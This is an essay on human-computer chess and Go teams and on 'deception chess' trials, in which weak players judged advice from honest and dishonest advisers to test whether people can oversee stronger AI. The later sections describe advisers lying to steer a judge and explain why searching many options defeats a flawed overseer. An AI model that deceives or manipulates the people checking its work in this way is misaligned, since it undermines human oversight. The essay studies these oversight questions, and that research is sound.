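The 1996 version used only one program, Fritz 4. It showed its two best moves and Althöfer, as the "boss", chose between them, according to *Double Stockfish with CCC as Boss vs. Houdini 3 Match*, a 2012 forum thread that quotes his website. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* lists among his papers a 1997 report of a human–machine team's win over the grandmaster Timoshchenko.

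In the next version, List-3-Hirn, two programs each listed several moves and Althöfer could choose any move from either list. Althöfer (1998) reports that this team beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 in shuffle chess, in which the back-row pieces start in random order, so memorised openings are of little use to either side.

The score implies a rating about 90 points above Yusupov's, but eight games are too few to establish that. If two players are equal and half of their games are drawn, each has a 23% chance of scoring at least 5–3 over eight games. The result also doesn't show how much Althöfer added, because the programs didn't play Yusupov without him. *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* states that teams of an amateur and commercial programs reached world-class level. That may be true, but the programs were improving quickly too.

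### How large was the gain?

Althöfer (2015), in *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*, puts the gain at 200 rating points, for programs and opponents of many strengths between 1985 and 1997. The forum thread gives a margin of 50 points either way. About 130 games would give roughly that margin if the games were all comparable and the ratings of the programs and opponents were exact. But the programs kept changing, and computer ratings come from a different pool from human ones, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

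Althöfer (2016), in *Computer-Aided Go*, adds that the gain didn't depend on the human's own chess strength. If this held for very weak players, the ability to choose moves would depend little on the ability to play them. But Althöfer was the chooser in the games described here, and his strength hardly varied. In the passage from his website, he says only that the estimate "should hold" for other choosers of average club strength.

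His 1985 article proposed a better test. Two players each receive the same pair of programs and play each other, so that any lasting difference in results comes from how they choose. A series of such matches between players rated 1200, 1600 and 2000 would show directly how the ability to choose grows with playing strength.

### Would a coin have done as well?

Two different programs might play better together than alone even if nobody judged their moves. In 1988 Althöfer tested this by tossing a coin whenever two programs, Rebel 5 and Novag Forte A, disagreed. The coin-tossing team scored 8–8 against Rebel 5 and 8½–7½ against Forte A. He had expected the coin tosses to weaken the team.

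The coin-toss result is useful evidence that the human contributed. A team 200 points stronger than each program should have scored about 24 points in those 32 games. Choosing by coin scored 16½, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Mixing these two programs at random therefore produced far less gain than Althöfer reports for his own choices. However, the test used different programs from most of his games, and the opponents were computers.

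This doesn't show that he recognised the better moves, because he was partly judging the programs that proposed them. He also controlled their thinking time, and in later years he watched their searches and used their main lines and scores. For one tournament in 1996 he paired two programs without practising with them first. He did terribly, and blamed his inability to interpret one program's scores. When one program was much stronger than the other, he found it hard to trust an attractive move from the weaker one. In some games he chose the same program's move every time the two disagreed.

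### Knowing whom to trust

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) used a simulation to separate judging moves from finding them. Their team paired Maia, a network that imitates human players, at a level of about 1900, with a Leela network of nearly the same strength. Neither looked ahead. When they disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. With each kind of chooser, the team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish. The last column converts the scores into rating points with the usual formula.

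| Who chose | Score | Compared with Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 0.352 | −36 |
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 0.400 | 0 |
| Stockfish 14, looking one ply ahead | 0.478 | +55 |
| Stockfish 14, best result at greater depths | 0.501 | +71 |
| Network trained to pick the adviser | 0.544 | +101 |
| "Oracle" that simulated the rest of the game | 0.799 | +311 |

A random choice scored between Maia and Leela, which agrees with Althöfer's coin experiment.

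Stockfish at its greatest depth would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves, which makes it about 550 points stronger than Maia. Yet choosing between the two proposals improved the team by only about 70 points. Part of the reason is that a list of two leaves out good moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein also point out that Stockfish scores a move as if Stockfish would play the rest of the game. A sharp move may be best for a player who can follow it up precisely but poor for Maia, which can't.

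The trained network did better without seeing the proposed moves. It received only the position and learned from game results which adviser to follow there. It also learned some chess, since it attended more to pieces under attack than to others, but it was not built to compare two particular moves. A human could improve a team in the same way, by learning that one program plays endings badly and the other defends well. Althöfer had the chance to learn this because he tested his programs intensively before using them.

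The oracle's score shows how much the right choices could have improved the result. No player could use its method, which required knowing exactly how the opponent would reply. The oracle rarely chose the weaker adviser, which suggests that a few decisions accounted for much of the possible gain.

### When one adviser is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia at the same level and paired it with increasingly strong Leela networks. Stockfish and a trained network could both still improve on Leela alone at the first step, but neither could with the two strongest Leelas. The oracle still found useful choices, so Maia's moves were sometimes better, but the other two choosers couldn't identify those cases.

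A short calculation shows why this is so hard. Suppose a judge picks the better of two moves 64% of the time, as in the earlier example with two candidates. If the advisers are equally good, following her judgement improves the team. But if one adviser has the better move in 95% of disagreements, she will be right only about 9% of the time when she prefers the other adviser's move. She should always follow the stronger adviser unless her own judgement is right more than 95% of the time.

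The same applies to a person choosing between an engine's top two moves. As the engine's first choice becomes more reliable, the person must judge better just to avoid making the play worse.

### Freestyle chess

Althöfer and his student Timo Klaustermeyer introduced freestyle chess in 2004. Each team has a captain and may use any help, including other people, books, databases and programs. The captain can play a move that no program proposed, so freestyle results are weaker evidence about choosing among proposed moves than 3-Hirn results are.

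Shoresh and Loewenstein count eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Teams of humans and programs, known as centaurs, consistently took first place, although programs were already stronger than any human. Two American amateurs rated about 1700 and 1400, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first of the large events in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters.

Such a win shows that strong players weren't needed, but not that the weak ones judged moves well. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a blog post that Regan co-wrote, describes how someone who can't judge chess positions could correct a program that plays perfectly except in one position. Alice, who only has to recognise checkmate, has the program play both sides after its recommended move. If her side loses, she tests each of the other legal moves in the same way and plays one that wins, if there is one.

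With 35 legal moves and 80 plies left to play, this could take 2,800 program moves for a single decision. Real programs err in more than one position, and the post leaves some of the harder cases open. Still, the example shows that a patient operator can get better play from a program than it produces on its own.

Users of a computer-chess forum argued in 2012 about whether centaurs did anything more than this. In the thread *Humans are better at positional chess, Corr. chess proves it*, mwyoung described stepping forwards and backwards through a line so that the engine searched it more deeply. He said this let him find better moves than the engine found alone, although his understanding of chess was inferior to the engine's. Another poster replied that if the procedure were mindless, a programmer could script it and have a stronger engine. A third thought a better player would do it better.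 Nobody in the exchange tested such a script or compared operators.

A human's opportunities can also disappear as programs improve. In 2005, the correspondence player Arno Nickel, with help from Fritz and other programs, won two games of a three-game match against the chess machine Hydra. One win followed an endgame mistake by Hydra that, according to a poster in the forum discussion, no top program of 2012 would have made.

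A human working with today's engines can still help by choosing what to analyse or which opening to prepare. The case for having the human pick the better of two moves in an ordinary position is weak. The best centaur results date from when programs had weaknesses that an experienced user could name, and the simulation suggests that even a strong judge adds little to a much stronger partner.

### The same idea in Go

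The Wiki's list of Althöfer's papers includes a 2003 experiment in Go with 20 choices. A human choosing among 20 moves does much more of the work than one choosing between two, and has many more chances to overrate a poor move.

In Go, too, the more striking results came from players who could use programs however they liked. In his 2016 paper, Althöfer describes Gerhard Knop, whose best rating in ordinary tournaments corresponded to about 4 kyu. On a server where players have an average of 36 hours per move, Knop used several programs and reached 9.4 dan, second among all accounts. The next player was at 6.3 dan. But Althöfer doesn't give a rating for the same programs playing full-size games there on their own, so it is unknown how much Knop contributed.

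In 2014 and 2015 the amateur Manja Marz, with a European rating of 2280, teamed up with the program CrazyStone, which was about as strong. They lost their first game against a player rated 2380 and then won two. Later they lost to an opponent rated 2537, and to a professional who had given them three handicap stones. The team may have been somewhat stronger than either partner, but five games are too few to be sure. Althöfer concluded that a human needs a lot of experience to read the program's analysis properly.

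He also noticed that for long stretches of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, CrazyStone and another commercial program, Zen, predicted the likely winner far better than the professionals and amateurs commenting online. Neither program was yet as strong as the top professionals. On this evidence, a weaker player can sometimes judge a game better than a stronger one, at least when the weaker player is a program that estimates winning chances directly.

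### Letting the public vote

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game against anyone who wanted to vote on the internet. Four young experts, Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, recommended moves for the World team. The public had a day to vote, and the team played the most popular move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

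The World played far better than its average voter could have. However, voters could read the experts' reasons, as well as extensive analysis on a public forum where strong players contributed. For most of the game they followed Krush, who organised much of this work. Near the end, at move 58, her recommendation didn't appear in time, and the voters chose a different move and soon lost. The voters may therefore have done well mainly by identifying a good adviser.

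Magnus Carlsen played a similar game on Chess.com in April and May 2025. More than 143,000 people took part, and each side had 24 hours per move. The game began from a shuffled starting position. Promoters of this form of chess also call it "freestyle", but it is unrelated to centaur chess. The World forced a draw by repeating the position on its 32nd move. Carlsen said his opponents had played very soundly from the start, though not very adventurously.

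A large vote can be very reliable if the voters' errors are independent. If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of picking the better of two moves, the majority will be right 99.9% of the time. But voters who have read the same recommendation don't judge independently.

Neither game shows how much the crowd's play depended on its own judgement and how much on the quality of the proposals it saw. Showing the recommendations to some voters and only a list of moves to the rest would separate the two. A single game is also weak evidence of a crowd's strength. A draw against Carlsen is an excellent result for a club player, but much less surprising from a team that has a day for every move and may include grandmasters.

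### Accepting a computer's solution

A person who chooses among proposals has to be willing to reject one. Emmen (2015), in *Checkmate! The willingness to accept computer aid*, tested this at Leiden University with 29 people who knew the rules of chess and rated their own skill at 4.1 out of 7 on average. Each solved six online puzzles in which the task was to find the fastest route to checkmate. The best result won 25 euros.

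Participants had no help with two of the puzzles. In two others, the screen showed a computer's suggestion. In the last two, they could ask the computer to solve the puzzle but would see its move only after committing to it. The computer's move was always reasonable but never the best. Each pair had an easy puzzle, with a win in one move, and a hard one, with a win in two.

| Type of help | Used the computer's move, easy | Used it, hard | Found the best move, both puzzles |
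|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35 of 58 |
| Visible suggestion | 11 of 29 | 23 of 29 | 13 of 58 |
| Hidden solution | 7 of 29 | 8 of 29 | 19 of 58 |

People were much more willing to accept a move they could see than one they couldn't, even though seeing it gave them the chance to find its fault. Emmen suggests that seeing the suggestion makes people feel in control, so they accept it without checking it properly. The result on the easy puzzle is more worrying, because a checkmate in one move is about the simplest thing in chess to verify, and 11 of 29 people still submitted a move that didn't give it.

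The table probably exaggerates the effect. Some participants had already thought of the suggested move, and one said it was nice to have an idea confirmed. Each puzzle appeared with only one type of help, so nobody knows how many participants would have chosen the same move unaided. The puzzles without help may also have been easier. Participants worked at home, unsupervised.

More skilled players used the computer's move less often in the hard puzzles, but the correlation was modest (−0.375). Emmen found no significant relation with skill for the visible suggestion alone. Some people became suspicious after a bad experience. One participant handed a puzzle to the computer, saw the result, and resolved not to trust it again.

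## Trials with honest and dishonest advisers

Althöfer's programs and the young experts who advised the World team were all meant to find good moves. In 2023 a few chess players tried a harder case, in which some advisers wanted the player to lose. They were testing a claim from AI safety that people can judge work they couldn't have produced.

### The claim and its examples from games

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including sports and games. A game is worth watching, he wrote, only if most spectators can tell who won, who is ahead and who is playing well, but playing well must also be hard enough for the best players to stand out. OpenAI planned to have AI do much of its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people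 intend, while people checked the results. This would save effort only if checking the research was easier than doing it.

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argued that if people couldn't judge performances better than their own, there could be no professional athletes, because nobody would know whether they were any good. He also called chess really easy to evaluate, since anyone can see who won without understanding the strategy.

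Seeing who won a game takes no skill, but telling who is ahead can be hard even for experts. Commentators on AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol didn't know who was ahead until just before Lee resigned. Chess spectators also have commentators and engine scores to tell them which moves are good, so a game's popularity is weak evidence that its audience could judge the moves without help. Leike himself noted that judging a chess position well can be difficult.

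Leike also mentioned two limits to his argument. Something designed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate, and his example was the exploits against superhuman Go programs. He also left open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, as when a programmer reviews code without running it. In chess, the equivalent of running the code is playing the move and seeing what happens.

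### Two objections

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that people get the intuition from problems in the class NP, such as solving equations or guessing passwords. But NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it's no surprise that checking them is easy. Participants in the discussion that followed attributed much of the difficulty of checking other problems to the requirement that a solution work in every case, especially when an adversary can look for the exception. A strong chess move has to meet that requirement because it must hold up against every reply.

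One response was that people don't have to find the exception themselves. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. Leike had made the same argument about bugs. A club player can likewise confirm a refutation she couldn't have found, but she can't be sure her advisers have found every one.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth describes this as a deep disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano, who Wentworth believes sees checking solutions as generally easy. Chess is useful for studying this disagreement because an engine can show afterwards what the judge missed.

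Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a powerful search for solutions defeats a flawed judge. The more possibilities a proposer can search, the more likely it is to find a wrong one that looks right to the judge. The noisy-judge calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the club player's estimates have random errors with standard deviation s, and a bad move is worse than a good one by s. If the bad move is chosen arbitrarily, she will prefer it about 24% of the time. If an adviser chooses the one she overrates most from ten equally bad moves, she will prefer it to the good move about 68% of the time. No real adviser knows her errors that precisely, so 68% is an upper limit for this example.

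One defender of the claim replied that people can become better judges by splitting a task into parts and having AI systems criticise the work. In chess, the player would have other advisers who can point out what is wrong with a move. Yudkowsky proposed testing a similar arrangement, in which a weak player gets advice from stronger players, some of whom are lying.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, had already suggested a version with computer advisers. In their basic design, a player gets one adviser, far stronger than either player in the game, and knows only the probability that it is friendly. They proposed finding the probability below which the player would do better to ignore the advice. If a player would score 50% alone, 99% by always obeying a friendly adviser and 0% by always obeying a hostile one, then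 always obeying improves the expected score only when the adviser is more than about 50% likely to be friendly. Any ability to judge the advice should lower that threshold.

Miller and colleagues also noted that the friendly adviser may have to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong, because the best moves can look very odd to a human.

### A win with the wrong adviser trusted

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first of two games that put Yudkowsky's idea into practice. Each player had one honest adviser and two dishonest ones, and discussed the moves with them in an online chat. The whole game had to fit into three hours. In both games, the opponent was the engine Komodo, set to a low level.

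| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | About 800–900 on the US federation's scale | New to chess |
| Advisers | Up to about 1500–1600 on the same scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Nominally 1600; Zane's estimate is 1200–1300 on the US scale | Nominally 1400 on Chess.com, which is somewhat inflated |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% confident that a dishonest one was honest | Sure that one was lying; later identified the other |

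The first player, Alex, would have had an expected score of only about 9% against an opponent rated 400 points higher. His win therefore suggests that the advice helped, but he may not have been able to tell good advice from bad. According to *Deception Chess*, the dishonest advisers recommended mostly good moves in the first half of the game, so Alex would have done reasonably well by following any of them. Komodo also gave away pawns. One of the dishonest advisers thought the game could quite likely have been turned against Alex if the engine had held out for another 15 moves.

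Alex tried to judge the moves and spent little effort working out who was lying. He wrote that his advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but would not otherwise have considered. He found it much easier to compare the positions that different moves led to than to find the best move himself. This is direct testimony for Leike's claim from a player rated several hundred points below his advisers.

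But this testimony is about how easy the judging felt, and an easy judgement can be wrong. The weaker players in Cowley and Byrne's experiment judged lines they had followed move by move, and were right no more often than chance. Alex's game offers only a few choices to check. At move 7 he turned down a bishop move that an engine later rated about as good as the one he played. At move 17 he made White's first big mistake, a pawn push recommended by a dishonest adviser. The honest adviser, Zane, hadn't noticed Black's best reply and so couldn't warn him.

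At move 21, Zane recommended an active queen move. A dishonest adviser argued that the queen might get trapped there, and Alex chose a quieter queen move. The engine later showed that the quiet move was best and that the queen could have been trapped after the active one. The dishonest adviser had not believed the warning and had meant to steer Alex towards a weaker move.

On one of the most important decisions of the game, the liar gave better advice than the honest adviser, which helps explain why Alex trusted the wrong person. When advisers make mistakes of their own, the quality of their moves is an unreliable guide to their honesty. Alex's 70% confidence doesn't prove overconfidence, because a well-calibrated person who is 70% confident will still be wrong 30% of the time.

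Suspicion also had a drawback. At move 30, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler ending that he considered winning, but the others distrusted the idea and Alex played something else. Alex said he had avoided positions that looked risky even when his advisers strongly recommended them. That policy is sensible when advisers may be lying, but it leads a player to reject some of the strong, strange moves he most needs help to find. It did no harm in this game because Komodo was already losing.

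Miller and colleagues had suggested a procedure that would have made the game more informative. The player picks a move before hearing any advice, then keeps it or switches to one the adviser proposes. An engine could score each switch, which would show directly how often advice led to a better move and how often to a worse one.

### A loss with the liars identified

In the second game the player was a novice, and the skill gap between him and his advisers was much larger than in the first. He had some trouble with chess notation and once moved a different pawn from the one his advisers had suggested. He still reached a promising position, partly because the engine made mistakes.

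The novice made the decisive mistake on his 22nd move. His knight could take a rook in the corner, but White's queen was attacking his queen. The honest adviser insisted that taking the rook was a terrible blunder, but the novice took it at once. White captured his queen and checkmated him twelve moves later. Zane mainly blamed the shortage of time. The novice had been deciding quickly for fear of running out, although the game used little more than two of the three hours.

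White's refutation was a single capture, which the novice probably could have understood if he had stopped to look. His mistake therefore provides little evidence about whether weak players can follow a strong player's reasoning, but it does show that a correct warning is no help to a player who doesn't take the time to check it.

After the game the novice was sure that one adviser had been lying. He had not realised that there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he named the other with 90% confidence. He gave these answers after losing his queen, so they are weak evidence of what he knew while playing. Still, he lost despite having good reason to doubt the people whose advice he followed, whereas Alex won while trusting a liar.

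Readers disagreed about whether confusion over notation spoiled the test. One argued that people who take advice from advanced AI will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should anticipate such errors. Another replied that a novice who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if every adviser were honest. Both may be right, but testing the second reader's point would require a control game in which the same novice has three honest advisers. If he lost that game too, dishonest advice would not be needed to explain his original loss.

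### Playing it out

The player could avoid judging moves if the advisers had unlimited time. Whenever they disagreed, he could have them play complete games against each other from that position and follow the winner. A dishonest adviser could win those games only by recommending good moves, so the player would get good moves either way.

Zane ruled this out because nobody could test a plan for controlling advanced AI by first trying it in another galaxy. But one reader pointed out that it is hard to say where discussion ends and play begins. If one adviser says that a rook move loses a piece, and another answers that the queen then wins it back, they have already played three or four plies. The more time they have, the more the discussion becomes a game whose result the player can see.

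### Two debates in writing

In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis removed the time limit and asked readers to judge single moves. He chose two positions and wrote arguments for two competing moves in each. The exercise was aimed at players rated below about 1500 on FIDE's scale. The arguments were fixed in the first position, but in the second, readers could question both advisers, and Willis answered for each.

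Five readers gave a view on the first position. Three preferred the weaker move, an exchange of queens, including the strongest reader, rated 2100 by the US federation, and another rated 1900 on Chess.com. The other two leaned towards the better move, a quiet queen move. One was rated about 1400 on Chess.com. The other favoured it partly because it looked like something a computer would find, a reason based on how Willis had built the puzzle rather than on the move's merits. Willis conceded that the two moves were too close in strength, since Black stood better after either.

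The gap between the two recommended moves was much larger in the second position. The truthful adviser recommended a modest pawn move that left White two pawns ahead by an engine's score. The dishonest adviser recommended pushing the same pawn two squares, which left White two pawns behind. One reader, who estimated their own Chess.com rating at about 1450, questioned both advisers at length and chose the losing move with about 75% confidence. The reader thought more time could have raised their confidence to about 85%.

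The mistake is too large to be explained by a slightly inaccurate sense of the position. A judge whose estimates were off by a random 100 centipawns would get a four-pawn difference the wrong way round only about once in 400 tries. The reader had accepted a false claim that one capture by Black didn't work, and had spent the questions on other replies. Willis thought that asking the truthful adviser about the capture would have exposed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe.

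That decision might not have been easy. After the answer was revealed, the reader checked the position with Stockfish and reported that even 12 plies later it wasn't clear why Black was winning. This weakens the argument that people can readily confirm a flaw once someone points it out. The refutation of taking the rook in the second game was easy to confirm because it won a queen at once. The refutation here left White with extra material but a bad position, so a player had to judge the final position correctly to see that it was a refutation.

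One reader's error can't show how often this happens. Willis also wrote both sides of the debates and was a weaker player than at least one of the readers, and the published diagram of the second position lacked a white knight until a reader noticed. But in one clear case, confirmed by an engine, a patient player with access to an honest adviser still chose a losing move.

### When general principles replace concrete lines

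In the second game, the novice could follow so little that the advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two. They argued mostly about general strategy, and Zane observed that the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions in those terms.

In most positions, sound principles support several different moves. In Willis's first debate, a reader liked the queen exchange because it would double White's pawns and leave Black solid, and both points were reasonable. The other move was better because a black bishop would later reach a dominating square, but how much that mattered depended on the specific moves that followed. Willis doubted that arguing from basic principles would help, because both sides could probably do it equally well.

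Concrete lines help only readers who can check them. The reader rated about 1450 first favoured the truthful adviser in that debate, but grew suspicious when the adviser gave a long line that was impossible to verify. The reader also noticed that the line left out a strong bishop move, and switched to the other side. Stockfish later confirmed that the bishop move was best, so the reader had found a real flaw in the honest adviser's analysis but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The same reader estimated that they could check lines of up to about three moves, and that beyond this their choice depended on which adviser was more persuasive.

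A rule of thumb about the arguments themselves worked a little better for one reader. This reader, rated about 1400, couldn't follow either position in the time available, but distrusted advisers who proposed drastic changes without covering all the opponent's replies, and so chose the better side in both debates. The reader rated 2100 noticed one of the same omissions in the first debate and still chose the weaker move. With so few readers, the rule's success could easily be luck.

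The trials therefore fit the idea that a larger gap in skill makes players shift from checking lines to weighing principles and personalities, but they can't establish it. The two games differed in the player's experience and command of notation as well as in the skill gap. None of the advisers was close to master strength, let alone an engine's, and the opponents were weak enough to lose through their own mistakes. Zane had planned more and longer games, but later wrote that only two were played.

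### A baseline without deception

A commenter, Muireall, suggested starting with the simpler question of whether a player can tell which of two honest engines is stronger, and how that depends on the gap in strength between them. The proposed experiment needs only one person.

The player first plays a series of games with help from an engine about as strong as they are, and the results give the pair a rating. They repeat this with stronger engines, each about 300 points above the last. Then they get help from two engines at once without knowing which is which. In one version they see only each engine's preferred move and its score. In another they can also look at the lines behind the moves, and in a third they can use the engines however they like, including playing them against each other.

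Suppose a player performs at 1800 with advice from the weaker engine and 2100 with advice from the stronger one. If the player can tell good advice from bad, their rating with both engines advising should be close to 2100. A player who is only guessing should perform near 1950 if every decision matters equally. If rare blunders decide games, Muireall expected a guessing player to perform closer to 1800, since accepting even some of the weaker engine's blunders would lose games.

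Muireall wanted to know whether it is easier to tell apart engines rated 1800 and 2100 or engines rated 2700 and 3300, and whether there is a level beyond which the player can only guess. A player might even favour the weaker engine because its moves are more like their own. This would be worth testing in Go too, given how professionals first reacted to AlphaGo's stranger moves.

The experiment would need about 45 games under each condition, if none are drawn, to distinguish a performance rating of 1950 from one of 2100 by two standard errors. At three hours a game, that is about 135 hours per condition. Scoring the individual choices with an engine would give an answer sooner. Muireall didn't plan to run the experiment, doubting that any result would change people's minds about the larger questions of AI risk.

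Muireall also suggested replacing the human with a simple program that chooses between the engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein came close to this in a 2025 simulation, where the choosers stopped adding anything once one adviser was much stronger. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) also studies advice in games between engines, with a strong helper that intervenes on a limited number of moves. The helper is always on the player's side, so the player has no reason to doubt it. Between 2024 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which people chose blind between a stronger and a weaker engine, or one that repeated the games with dishonest advisers on a larger scale.
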